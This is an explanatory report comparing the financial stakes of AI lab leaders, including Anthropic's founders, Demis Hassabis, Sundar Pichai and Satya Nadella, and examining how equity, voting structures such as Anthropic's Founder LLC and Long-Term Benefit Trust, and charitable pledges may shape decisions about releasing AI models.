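Dario Amodei sold 1.4% of his holding. His remaining 237.3 million shares were worth about $19.7 billion at the offering price and $23.1 billion at the first-day closing price of $97.17. He now has enough cash to stay very rich if Anthropic fails, but almost all of his Anthropic wealth still depends on the share price.

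Anthropic's share price fell below $83 on November 24 and reached a low of $73.85 the next day, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. By the close on December 3 it had risen to $121.04. Over those eight days, the paper value of Amodei's stake rose from $17.5 billion to $28.7 billion. A 10% move from the December price would change it by about $2.9 billion, almost the same as Brockman's exposure to OpenAI.

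About 303 million more shares will become eligible for sale from December 15, as employees' lock-ups start to end, according to *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 10.9%* from MarketBeat, a news feed for investors. Heavy selling by staff could push the price down again.

### How fast the valuation rose

Anthropic's valuation rose from $623 million in its first large funding round, in 2021, to $183 billion in September 2025, according to Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025). The February 2026 figure in the table comes from the analysis site Penchan (2026), a weaker source, and the May figure comes from Anthropic.

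| Date | Valuation | Valuation at the listing as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $623 million | about 2,400 |
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | 24 |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | 8.2 |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | 3.9 |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | 1.6 |
| November 2026, at $83 a share | about $1.5 trillion | 1 |

The founders' wealth grew more slowly than these multiples imply, because Anthropic kept issuing shares. Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian investor who led the 2021 round, told Äripäev that several later rounds had heavily diluted his firm's stake. The same rounds would have diluted the founders' stakes. Anthropic also took in about $118 billion from the offering and the private sale, which accounts for roughly a fifth of the increase in its valuation since May.

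In May 2025, Anthropic offered to buy back shares from current and former staff at its March valuation of $61.5 billion, with a limit of $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Eighteen months later, each founder sold 140 times that limit in a single day and kept nearly all of their stake.

Reports of Anthropic's current market value are inconsistent. Mint gives $1.75 trillion at the close of the first day of trading, while CNA gives $1.63 trillion for December 3, even though the shares cost about a quarter more by then. The two figures evidently use different share counts, so the share price is a better guide to changes in the founders' wealth.

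### How the founders control shareholder votes

In September 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reported that Anthropic wanted its founders to keep control despite their small stakes, and put Amodei's stake at about 2%. Anthropic created a single Class F share and issued it to the Founder LLC, whose members are the seven founders. At SpaceX and Meta, by contrast, the founders' own shares carry ten votes each.

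According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Class F share has 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. These include the election of directors, except the majority whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects. The Class A shares that the public can buy have one vote each and together hold the other 49.9%.

Each founder has one vote inside the LLC, however many Anthropic shares they own, and the majority decides how the LLC uses the Class F share. If outside investors proposed abolishing the Class F share's special votes and four of the seven founders were opposed, the LLC would cast its entire 50.1% of the vote against the proposal. The proposal would then fail even if the other three founders voted their own Class A shares for it and every other shareholder did the same.

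The founders also have the votes attached to their own shares. Each holds about 3.2% of the Class A stock, which carries about 1.6% of the total votes. When all seven agree, they cast about 61% of the votes, nearly the same share as Zuckerberg alone casts at Meta.

Anthropic's largest corporate shareholders have no ordinary votes. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* puts Amazon's stake at 14.7% of the company and Google's at 13.7%. Both hold Class N shares, which generally gain a vote only when sold to an unrelated buyer. Amazon owns about eight times as many shares as Dario Amodei, but he has far more voting power.

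New Class A shares would reduce the 1.6% that each founder holds personally, but not the LLC's 50.1% of voting rights. Anthropic tells investors that the special votes do not depend on the founders' economic stake and cannot be diluted, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which draws on a CNBC report.

Founder control can end if fewer than three founders remain in the LLC for 90 consecutive days, which starts a 450-day transition. Anthropic then redeems the Class F share for nothing, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Five of the seven founders would have to leave, and the share would keep its votes for about a year and a half afterwards. Control could become much more concentrated before then if the majority rule applies to whoever remains, since two people could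 direct the 50.1% once only three founders are left.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single Class T share that generally lets it, rather than the other shareholders, elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. Anthropic created the Trust in 2023, and it is meant to have five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security.

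Anthropic describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". The Class T share also has no claim on profits, so the Trust's holding does not gain value when Anthropic does. Altman's lack of OpenAI equity reflects a similar principle, but at Anthropic it applies to the people who choose the directors rather than to the chief executive.

Anthropic's directors can own stock, and only the trustees are supposed to have no financial interest at all. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, has about 176,000 shares worth $21 million. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix and Anthropic's lead independent director, has stock units worth about $1.1 million. A charitable fund that he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the offering, but he would not personally profit from them. These stakes are small next to the founders'.

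Because the Trust can elect most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company and exempts it from some governance rules. Anthropic plans to use the exemption only for its nominating and governance committee. According to a Financial Express article on the amended prospectus, independent directors make up a majority of the board and all of the audit and compensation committees.

The Trust gives Anthropic a check on its chief executive that SpaceX and Meta lack, because directors elected by the Trust could remove Dario Amodei even if he objected.

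However, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, his analysis of the filing, that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes on a few special matters but no claim on profits. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust will run Anthropic only once enough founders have left, and that it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

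### Why the founders kept the votes

Anthropic argues in its filing that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The company wants its leaders to be able to put the public good ahead of the market, and it warns investors that its decisions may conflict even with their long-term financial interests. Musk makes the same case for founder control of SpaceX. Investors cannot vote Amodei out if they lose money because he keeps the promise he made on the day of the listing, to take as long as necessary over safety.

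*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also compares the structure with that of the New York Times. Unlike Musk and Zuckerberg, no Anthropic founder has individual control. Dario Amodei needs three other founders to direct the Class F share. Even if his sister always sides with him, he needs two more. If he became reckless, four of his co-founders could use the share against him.

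Anthropic's founders have billions of dollars at stake in the decisions they control. If a long delay to a new model reduced the company's share price by 5%, each founder would lose about $1.4 billion on paper, and any four who cast the deciding votes in the LLC would together lose nearly $6 billion. The trustees would lose nothing. The founders' personal losses would be much smaller if they carried out their pledge to give away 80% of their equity, but they still own most of the equity they pledged.

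Sharing the votes among seven people does little to answer this objection. It protects Anthropic from one founder's bad judgment or ambition, but all seven have almost the same financial interest in a high valuation. If money biases one of them towards an early release, it probably biases the other six too. Equal stakes have a smaller advantage, since no founder can gain much more than the others from a decision that raises the share price.

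The Class F share also has little to do with most safety decisions, because companies rarely ask shareholders whether to release a model. The trustees, who have no money at stake, cannot veto a release either, though they can choose directors who would dismiss a careless chief executive. Their influence on the threshold judgment is therefore indirect, while Dario Amodei, who has $28.7 billion at stake, has been one of the two people who make it.

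If the trustees' directors did dismiss him, the employees might decide whether the dismissal lasted, as OpenAI's employees in effect did in 2023. Mint cites an estimate by the research firm Sacra that about 2,800 Anthropic employees hold at least $1 million in vested equity before tax. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic allocates the employees' special votes almost entirely according to how many shares each has pledged to charity. The employees with the most say over the Trust would be those who had pledged the most stock, though they might still have a lot left.

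## The case for pledging the wealth away

If Dario Amodei gives away 80% of his Anthropic shares, as he has promised, a safety delay that cuts the share price by 5% will cost him about $290 million instead of $1.4 billion. He would still share in the company's losses, as investors want a chief executive to do, but he would have much less to gain from a risky release.

An extra dollar also matters less to someone who is already very rich. In *My Philanthropic Pledge* (2010), the investor Warren Buffett wrote that spending more than 1% of his fortune on his family would make them no happier or better off. A founder who keeps $4 billion of a $20 billion stake can already buy almost anything, and would be foolish to risk a catastrophe for a few hundred million more.

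### The founders' promise

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 26, 2026), Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. He argued that rich people have an obligation to help with the economic disruption that AI will cause, and he criticized a "cynical and nihilistic" belief within the technology industry that philanthropy is useless. As counterexamples he gave the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the US programme against HIV abroad, which he credited with helping to save tens of millions of lives. His larger fear was "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", a line quoted in *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026).

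These reasons concern inequality, not the incentives of people who judge whether a model is safe. Any effect on those judgments would be a side benefit.

Anthropic repeated the promise in its S-1 in October, in slightly narrower terms. The essay referred to the founders' wealth, while the filing covers 80% of their "personal equity in Anthropic", according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). The filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They are not legally binding, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients.

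The usual figure for the pledge is $112 billion, which comes from the founders' combined shares and the offering price:

1.69 billion shares × $83 × 80% = $112 billion.

The figure changes with the share price. The table starts with Forbes' January estimate of each founder's net worth, which was already out of date because investors were discussing a much higher valuation. The other rows show the value of the founders' shares, and the last row excludes the shares they sold in the offering.

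| Date | Average holding per founder | 80% of all seven holdings | Left to each founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | $3.7 billion | $21 billion | $0.7 billion |
| October 2026, last private price | $14.2 billion | $79 billion | $2.8 billion |
| November 18, at $83 a share | $20.0 billion | $112 billion | $4.0 billion |
| December 3, at $121.04 a share | $28.9 billion | $162 billion | $5.8 billion |

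The part each founder would keep grew almost eightfold in less than a year. A percentage pledge reduces a founder's exposure but sets no limit on it. If a founder instead promised to keep a fixed sum, such as $1 billion, and give away the rest, they would have nothing to gain personally from any further rise in the company's valuation.

### What has moved so far

Very little of the founders' stock has reached a charity. Amodei can vote 4.6 million shares held by donor-advised funds, worth about $560 million at the December price. If he donated them, he has fulfilled a little over 2% of his pledge. The funds have no annual payout requirement, so the money may not have reached a working charity yet.

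At least one founder also planned a gift to Trump Accounts, a US savings programme for children. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent mentioned it on television in November, according to an AP report on KSL, a Utah news site. In the remarks AP reported, he didn't name the founder or give an amount.

The founders' lock-up explains some of the delay. It ends 365 days after November 18, 2026, or after Anthropic reports its third-quarter results in 2027, whichever comes first, according to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. Some of their shares could be released around mid-May. Until then, the small size of their gifts is weak evidence of whether they will keep the promise. But each founder also received about $280 million in cash from the offering, and the lock-up doesn't stop them from giving that away.

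Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, both early backers of Anthropic, moved faster than its founders, who can still change their minds about giving away their shares. AP reported that the couple transferred their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally.

### The company's fund and the employee match

On October 18, Anthropic announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a separate charitable plan for stock that never belonged to the founders. Anthropic has since given the fund 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company on a fully diluted basis, worth about $102 billion at the December 3 price. The founders own roughly a tenth of the company, so they bear only about a tenth of the cost.

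The board may add another 2% of Anthropic's shares each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* stresses that these grants are discretionary and that Anthropic had not said whether the fund's stake would have a ceiling. Sultan and Shah's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* noted at the time that the company had not disclosed the baseline either. According to Canelakes, TechCrunch later reported that the baseline is the $83 offering price, which would put the first trigger at $124.50 a share. That number depends on one outlet's report, and as of November 23 Anthropic had only promised to publish details of the milestones in the coming months.

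If the report is right, the share price on December 3 was less than 3% below the trigger. A small further rise could therefore give the fund another 2% of the company, worth about $42 billion at $124.50 a share. Stock awards with market-value targets create the same kind of jump, but here the money would go to public causes and the board could decline to grant it.

About half of Anthropic's employees have pledged shares under a separate programme. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff. TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock and Anthropic would add about $53 billion in matching shares.

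The match makes the share price matter more to an employee who cares about charity. Someone who pledges 1,000 shares at the higher rate sends 4,000 to charity. A $10 rise in the share price then adds $40,000 to the gift, whereas keeping the original shares would have earned the employee only $10,000. Some employees who test models and write the reports that reach the chief executive may be in this position.

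Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will serve public purposes. About eight of those 20 percentage points come from the founders' pledges, which they can revoke.

### Why a donor may still want a higher valuation

A founder who plans to give money away can still want more of it, because a rise in Anthropic's shares would let them pay for more malaria treatment or AI safety research. A 5% fall from the December price would leave about $8 billion less for the causes the seven founders intend to support.

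How much this matters depends on how much a founder cares about those causes. Suppose a founder will give away a fraction *g* of the stake, and values a dollar for charity at *w* times a dollar to keep. One more dollar of stock is then worth this much to the founder:

(1 − *g*) + *g* × *w*.

With an 80% pledge, a founder who doesn't care about the causes (*w* = 0) values the extra dollar at 20 cents. A founder who cares equally about charity and personal wealth (*w* = 1) values it at a full dollar, as if there were no pledge, and at *w* = 2 the value rises to $1.80. The pledge therefore works best on selfish founders, but they are also the most likely to break it.

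Buffett's remark about the 1% supports both sides. He also wrote that the other 99% could have a huge effect on other people's health and welfare, so for him *w* was very high. The Anthropic founders may resemble him. AP describes a car journey on which Amodei and Jared Kaplan, then doctoral students with little money, discussed which charitable causes could do the most good. Such a long-standing interest makes them more likely to give the money away, and also more likely to want more to give.

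Defenders of the pledge can answer that a generous person also cares about the victims of a bad release. A selfish founder might accept a danger to strangers for $1 billion of personal gain, but a founder who wants to help strangers has a reason to count that danger in full, and money for global health would do little good after a catastrophe. This is a fair point if the founder has accurate information. It is less reassuring when the test results are ambiguous, because a good cause can make it easier to believe that a profitable risk is also the right one. Sam Bankman-Fried went to prison for fraud after becoming a leading funder of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. His generosity did not keep him careful with other people's money, though one case doesn't show that donors are reckless.

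The donor's motive may also weaken as the sums grow. Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, told AP that charitable money is hard to spend well. If the founders already have more than they can use effectively, another $8 billion would do less good than the first.

Transferring the shares to a foundation would solve the problem only if someone then sold them, because a foundation that kept them would still benefit from a higher valuation, as OpenAI's does. Once the pledged shares have been converted to cash or a diversified fund, that part of the wealth no longer gives the founder or the charity a reason to care about Anthropic's share price.

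### Reputation and control

Founders who pledge their wealth gain public trust before they give up any money. That trust could help Anthropic persuade the public or a regulator to accept its judgment about a model. Quartz read Amodei's essay partly as "a positioning statement" by a billionaire asking for limits on a technology his own company was racing to build. But critics can check whether the founders keep a public promise, and breaking it would embarrass them far more than never making it.

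Elon Musk criticised Anthropic's company fund on different grounds. The New Indian Express reports that he wrote on X, "I recommend giving the shares directly to the public," and pledged one of his SpaceX shares to every American child, a gift worth about $10.5 billion. The gift would be less than 2% of his SpaceX stake that is not tied to targets, but the recipients would decide how to use it.

Anthropic makes that decision itself. It wholly owns the fund, which is a limited liability company, like the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. The fund is therefore not subject to the payout and public filing rules for private foundations. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, said that under this arrangement "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary". Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities and not to use its equity for lobbying or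 political gifts.

A company that controls its own giving can also choose projects that help its business. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Corps, an Anthropic fellowship that places people at nonprofits, gives each host $10,000 and free Claude credits. The nonprofits may benefit a great deal, but Anthropic also gains users.

According to Sataua, a founder can give away 98% of the Class A shares held at the listing and still keep a vote in the Founder LLC. This gives founders one less reason than Zuckerberg has to delay giving. But the arrangement is in tension with Amodei's essay. In a passage quoted in the blog post *soup of numbers and operations*, he wrote that those leading the AI boom "should be willing to give away both their wealth and their power".

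### How often billionaires keep such promises

The best comparison is the Giving Pledge, which Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates started in 2010. Its signers promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity, during their lives or in their wills, but the promise is not legally binding. Nonprofit Quarterly counts 256 individuals, couples and families who have signed.

The most detailed assessment is the Institute for Policy Studies' *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), which calls the pledge "unfulfilled". Only one living signatory had given away half their wealth, according to eJewishPhilanthropy's *‘Old enough for a driver’s permit’*. Blasting News' *Giving Pledge* (2026), a weaker source that repeats the same research, names John and Laura Arnold as the exception. It also reports that the combined wealth of 32 of the original signers had grown 166% since 2010. Half of their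 present wealth is therefore about a third more than everything they owned when they signed.

The institute is a progressive think tank that wants higher taxes on the rich. Its figure for living signers makes the record look worse than it is, because they promised to give by the time they die and still have time to do so. Signers who have died are a better test, and Blasting News says that eight of those 22 had met the commitment.

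Almost 80% of the original signers' gifts went to their own foundations, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025). The signers still control that money, but this matters less for a founder's incentives than it does for charities, because the founder can no longer spend it privately.

A promise may not be what makes people give, either. *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge* (Lake, 2026) reports that Soros has given away an estimated 76% of his fortune. Some signers are leaving the pledge. *Good Riddance to the ‘Giving Pledge’* (Cowen, 2026) welcomes this trend and describes how the investor Peter Thiel has urged people to revoke their commitments. Fore mentions reports that Thiel gave Musk the same advice.

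If the Anthropic founders were no more reliable than the signers who have died, each would have about a 36% chance of carrying out the pledge. A founder would then keep, on average, about 71% of the wealth, so the personal stake behind a $20 billion holding would be about $14 billion instead of $4 billion. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 22 people, and the Anthropic founders promised a larger share of a newer fortune. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told AP that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects the sense of danger around AI to make its donors act faster.

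Buffett shows how slowly even a committed donor can give. He promised his fortune in 2006 and had donated at least $66 billion of stock when he died on December 1, 2026, but shares worth about $156.6 billion remained, according to IBTimes UK's *'Not Guilt, but Rather Gratitude'* (2026). His three children must distribute them by the end of 2034. In 2026 he had also changed the recipients from the Gates Foundation to his family's foundations, as WSOC-TV's *The Latest* recounts. The best argument for keeping a pledge revocable is that it lets a donor make such a change. The founders could keep that freedom even with an irrevocable gift by choosing the charities later, as donors to donor-advised funds already do.

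## The case for salaried leaders at Google and Microsoft

Anthropic's founders may take decades to give away their stakes, if they do so at all. Demis Hassabis sold his stake in DeepMind in 2014, when Google bought the laboratory he had founded four years earlier with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. He then ran it as an employee until August 2026. Suleyman took a similar job at Microsoft in 2024.

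An employee's shares in a large company cover all its businesses, so a single model has little effect on the shares' value. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) reports a net profit of $132 billion in 2025. Microsoft's operating income rose 21% to $155.2 billion in the year to June 2026, according to *'Working on reducing the cost of AI-powered services'*. Either company could hold back a model for three months and stay very profitable.

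If frontier models made up a fifth of Alphabet's value and a delay cut the value of that part by 5%, Alphabet's shares would fall 1%, and an employee with $100 million of them would lose $1 million. Dario Amodei would lose about $1.4 billion if a delay cut Anthropic's share price by 5%.

A rich parent company also spares a laboratory from raising money. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) argues that Google gave DeepMind a source of cash that OpenAI and Anthropic are still scrambling to find. Hassabis said his lab did not "feel any immediate pressure to make knee-jerk decisions" about making money from AI, according to JBizNews' *Google’s Nobel Prize-Winning AI Chief*. But Alphabet's free cash flow had turned negative by July 2026, so the pressure may have grown.

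An employee also has a boss. If Hassabis had wanted to release a model that Alphabet's management thought dangerous, chief executive Sundar Pichai could have stopped him, and the board could have stopped Pichai. SpaceX's directors have no such power over Musk. In October 2025 Alphabet's board added a Risk and Compliance Committee made up entirely of independent directors.

### Demis Hassabis

Google paid $650 million for DeepMind, and Hassabis made $136 million from the sale, according to The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*. Amodei's Anthropic shares are now worth more than 200 times that. Hassabis could have made more, because Meta offered a higher price, according to Fortune. JBizNews, drawing on Sebastian Mallaby's biography *The Infinity Machine*, reports that he chose Google because Mark Zuckerberg seemed as excited about virtual reality and 3D printing as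 about AI.

Alphabet does not publish Hassabis's pay or shareholding in its proxy statement. US rules generally require a listed company to disclose the pay of its chief executive, its finance chief and its three other highest-paid executive officers. Alphabet's statement of April 2026 covers 14 directors and executive officers, and Hassabis is not one of them, so he could have earned more than any executive whose pay it lists. He has since become Alphabet's chief scientist, and a later filing may include him if the company counts him as an executive officer in that post.

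The pay of Pichai's deputies gives a rough idea of how much Alphabet stock Hassabis might hold. Alphabet set 2026 pay targets of $30 million to $43 million for four of them, and all but $1 million of each is stock. The best paid, chief business officer Philipp Schindler, had about $161 million of unvested stock at the end of 2025. If Hassabis had the same amount, a 10% fall in Alphabet's shares would cost him about $16 million. He may well have much more, given how much companies now pay to keep AI researchers.

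DeepMind's British company files public accounts, but they would not show how much Alphabet stock Hassabis owns. UK law requires a large private company to report its directors' total pay and the pay of the highest-paid director, without naming that person. The company does not have to value shares that directors receive. The accounts might set an upper limit on Hassabis's cash pay for any year in which he was a director.

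Hassabis may also have a stake in Isomorphic Labs, the Alphabet drug-discovery subsidiary he still leads. Alphabet pays some employees according to the value of the subsidiary they work for. The news digest Briefly mentions a $2.1 billion charge for such pay at Waymo, the robotaxi company. Alphabet's list of executive awards does not cover Hassabis, so it does not show whether he has a similar award at Isomorphic.

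### Mustafa Suleyman

Suleyman left Google in 2022 and co-founded Inflection AI, a chatbot company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired him and most of Inflection's staff to build a consumer AI division. Microsoft did not buy the company but paid it about $650 million, mostly for a licence to use its models, according to press reports at the time. Inflection used much of the money to repay investors, and it is unclear how much Suleyman received for his own shares.

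Reid Hoffman, another Inflection co-founder, was a Microsoft director at the time, so he had an interest on both sides of the deal. He will leave the board in December 2026, according to Multiplayer.it's *Il calo di Xbox frena il compenso di Satya Nadella*.

Suleyman's Microsoft pay is as hard to establish as Hassabis's. News reports on Microsoft's October 2026 proxy statement give the pay of chief executive Satya Nadella but not Suleyman's. Senior Microsoft staff normally receive much of their pay in stock, so he probably has some exposure to the company's valuation, but there is no sound basis for estimating how much.

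Microsoft stock also gives its owners an indirect interest in OpenAI, since Microsoft held about 27% of that company in October 2025. If Microsoft delayed its own model and customers switched to ChatGPT, that stake would offset part of the loss. Alphabet's 13.7% stake in Anthropic gives it similar protection. These stakes reduce what either company would lose by delaying a model, but they also give both a reason to want their partners' models released.

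### Sundar Pichai's pay

Pichai's reported pay for 2025 was $10.9 million, including $2 million in salary and $8.8 million for personal security. The total is low because Alphabet normally grants him stock only once every three years. The table shows his March 2026 award. Fortune (2026) gives the maximum for the performance stock, and Briefly gives the maximums for Waymo and Wing, a drone delivery company.

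| Part of the award | Target value | Maximum value | Condition, besides staying in the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stock units | $84 million | $84 million | none |
| Performance stock units | $126 million | $252 million | Alphabet's shareholder return compared with that of other large companies |
| Waymo units | about $130 million | $260 million | rise in Waymo's value per unit |
| Wing units | about $45 million | $90 million | rise in Wing's value per unit |

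The maximums add up to $686 million, and three years of salary bring the total to $692 million, the figure in most headlines. Pichai could receive more if Alphabet's share price rises, because the total is based on roughly the price when the board granted the shares. One part of his previous award, from 2022, had a target value of $63 million. He received about $450 million of stock from it in February 2026, because he earned twice the target number of shares and the share price had more than tripled.

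About half of the maximum value of Pichai's award depends on the value of Alphabet's robotaxi and drone businesses. Alphabet could have tied part of the award to Google DeepMind's value in the same way but did not, so Pichai receives no set payment if a Gemini model succeeds.

The performance stock pays the most if Alphabet's return ranks in the top quarter of the S&P 100, an index of large American companies. Alphabet states that this ranking is the only financial measure in its executive pay programme. The formula does not include AI results or safety, although the board considers an executive's performance when it sets the size of an award.

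Pichai's award depends on how Alphabet ranks against other companies, which gives him more reason to accept an industry-wide slowdown than to slow down alone. If Alphabet alone held back a model, it could fall in the ranking. If every developer held back, the shares of Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia would probably fall too, so Alphabet's rank would change less.

Laurence's *Juste 692 millions pour le patron de Google* cites Bloomberg estimates that Pichai and his wife own about $500 million of Alphabet stock and that he has sold about $650 million. A 10% fall in Alphabet's share price would cost the couple about $50 million, a sixtieth of what Greg Brockman would lose from a 10% fall in OpenAI's valuation. Alphabet also forbids employees to use its shares as collateral for loans, so a falling price cannot trigger a demand for repayment, which Altman might face on loans backed by his startup shares.

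### Satya Nadella's pay

Microsoft paid Nadella $90.6 million for the year to June 2026, according to Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?*, which cites the Seattle Times. This included $77.5 million of stock (about 86% of the total), a $10.3 million cash bonus and a $2.5 million salary.

The total was about $6 million less than the year before. *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the drop to weaker Xbox revenue, and Multiplayer.it adds that every other division met or beat its targets. That explanation is incomplete, because his cash bonus rose from $9.56 million and the whole drop was in his stock award. Still, weak video game sales apparently held back his pay in a year when revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing business, grew 41%. An executive whose pay depends on such varied targets has less reason to risk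 everything on one AI model.

AI results affect the board's assessment of Nadella. In fiscal 2025, the board cited his expansion of AI infrastructure, the adoption of Microsoft's Copilot assistant and new security work, according to GeekWire. Nadella had asked for a smaller bonus in fiscal 2024 to take responsibility for cybersecurity, and Microsoft made security a formal measure of his pay the following year. That measure mainly concerns protecting Microsoft and its customers from hackers, rather than judging whether a model is safe to release. The news reports on his 2026 pay do not mention a measure of model safety, but Microsoft could add one, since it already scores security.

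Nadella's shareholding is modest for someone who has run Microsoft since 2014. Simply Wall St's *Microsoft Corporation* put it at 0.012% of the company, worth about $375 million. That figure appears to date from late 2024, but even if his stake has since doubled in value, a 10% fall in Microsoft's share price would cost him only about $75 million.

### Larry Page and Sergey Brin

Pichai and Hassabis work for Alphabet, which Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control together. Page and Brin hold most of the company's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Page has 27.4% of the total votes and Brin has 25.3%, for a combined 52.7%. Neither has a majority, so they must agree or win over other shareholders, whereas Musk and Zuckerberg each control their companies alone.

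Google's founders, Page and Brin, are both directors, and each takes a salary of $1 a year. Shareholders elect Alphabet's whole board annually and can remove a director without giving a reason. If the two founders agreed, they could replace the other directors, and the new board could dismiss Pichai.

Jain, in *Google Created 5 Billionaires Worth $553B*, reports Forbes estimates of $267.4 billion for Page's fortune and $246.1 billion for Brin's. If both fortunes were entirely Alphabet stock, a delay that lowered the share price by 1% would cost the two founders about $5 billion together, compared with about $5 million for Pichai and his wife. Some of the founders' money is surely elsewhere, but their loss would still be far larger.

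The case for salaried leaders therefore depends on who makes the final decision. No one among Google DeepMind's managers or on Alphabet's safety councils is likely to have billions of dollars at stake. But the founders, Page and Brin, are two of the richest shareholders in the world, and their votes would let them overrule a safety decision through the board. The published sources do not describe either of them doing so.

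### The risk of dismissal

An employee can also lose the job for being too cautious. In August 2026 Alphabet replaced Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind. Newsit's *Ντέμης Χασάμπης* presents the change as a promotion to chair of the laboratory and chief scientist of Alphabet, with Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously chief technology officer, taking over the laboratory's daily management. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, describes a major restructuring that followed model delays and a string of high-profile departures.

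There is no evidence that Alphabet moved Hassabis because he was cautious. He may have wanted more time for science, and the delays may have had purely technical causes. But Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026) reports that Pichai said the changes would speed up Alphabet's AI work. Kavukcuoglu has taken over with a public instruction to go faster, which may make it harder for him to tell Pichai that a model needs three more months of testing.

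Executives paid in stock that vests over time lose more if they are dismissed. According to Alphabet's filing, reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, Pichai's $84 million of ordinary stock units vest gradually until January 2029. If the board had dismissed him at the start of December 2026, he would have lost about $58 million of them at the grant price and kept only a proportional part of any performance stock he went on to earn. An Anthropic founder who lost an executive post would keep the vested shares, which are most of the holding. A salaried leader is therefore less exposed than a founder to a fall in the valuation, but may risk more by disagreeing with the boss.

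The threat is weaker for someone who is already rich. Hassabis has the money from the 2014 sale of DeepMind and a Nobel Prize, so he could resign over a dangerous release without worrying about money or finding another job. His departure would also embarrass Alphabet. A less famous successor with most of their wealth in unvested stock would have less bargaining power.

Hassabis accepted some loss of control when he sold DeepMind. *Book review*, an essay on Mallaby's biography, describes him as unenthusiastic about joining Google but tired of raising money. He made safety a formal condition of the sale, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026). Yet he told Mallaby that, although he was succeeding as an inventor of AI, he was failing as its steward because competition with China made it hard for one laboratory to slow down.

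He made a similar point to CNBC. CzechCrunch's *Má Nobelovku za chemii, fandí Liverpoolu* reports that he sympathised with calls to slow development but felt constrained by geopolitics and corporate pressures. He had sold his founder's stake twelve years earlier, so fear of losing a fortune was probably not what kept him from slowing down. The head of a laboratory also wants to make discoveries, keep talented researchers and stay ahead of rivals, and a salary does not remove those motives.

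## How well the holdings are known and how they compare

Meta publishes the exact number of shares Zuckerberg holds, while Alphabet's proxy statement does not list Hassabis's holding. Figures for the other leaders come from prospectuses, court proceedings, newspapers and rich lists, and sometimes differ by billions of dollars.

### Grading the evidence

Securities filings deserve the highest grade, A, because they give an exact number of shares on a stated date, and a company that misstates one in a prospectus risks lawsuits and penalties. But they can omit the head of a laboratory inside a bigger company, and they measure beneficial ownership rather than wealth. Musk keeps nearly 4.8 billion SpaceX shares in trusts, and the August filing that Chowdhury describes says he has sole power to vote and sell them. He may not be entitled to all the money from a sale, since a trustee can act for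 other people.

Sworn testimony is graded B. Witnesses risk prosecution if they lie, and opposing counsel can challenge their answers immediately, but witnesses tend to give round numbers. Brockman testified that his OpenAI stake was worth nearly $30 billion, and reports of his testimony give neither a share count nor a price per share. The estimate that he owns about 3.5% of the company assumes he was using the $852 billion valuation.

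A report from unnamed sources gets a C if an established news organisation publishes it and the people involved have a chance to dispute it. The account of Altman's Helion proposal meets both conditions. The reported 7% grant shows the risk of relying on such reports, because OpenAI's chair later said the board had never discussed a specific figure.

Rich lists are a weak source for a chief executive's stake while the company is private. Their estimates may rest on very little information, whereas a reporter's unnamed source may have seen documents showing the stake. The estimates become much more accurate once the company goes public, because anyone can multiply the number of shares in its filing by the share price.

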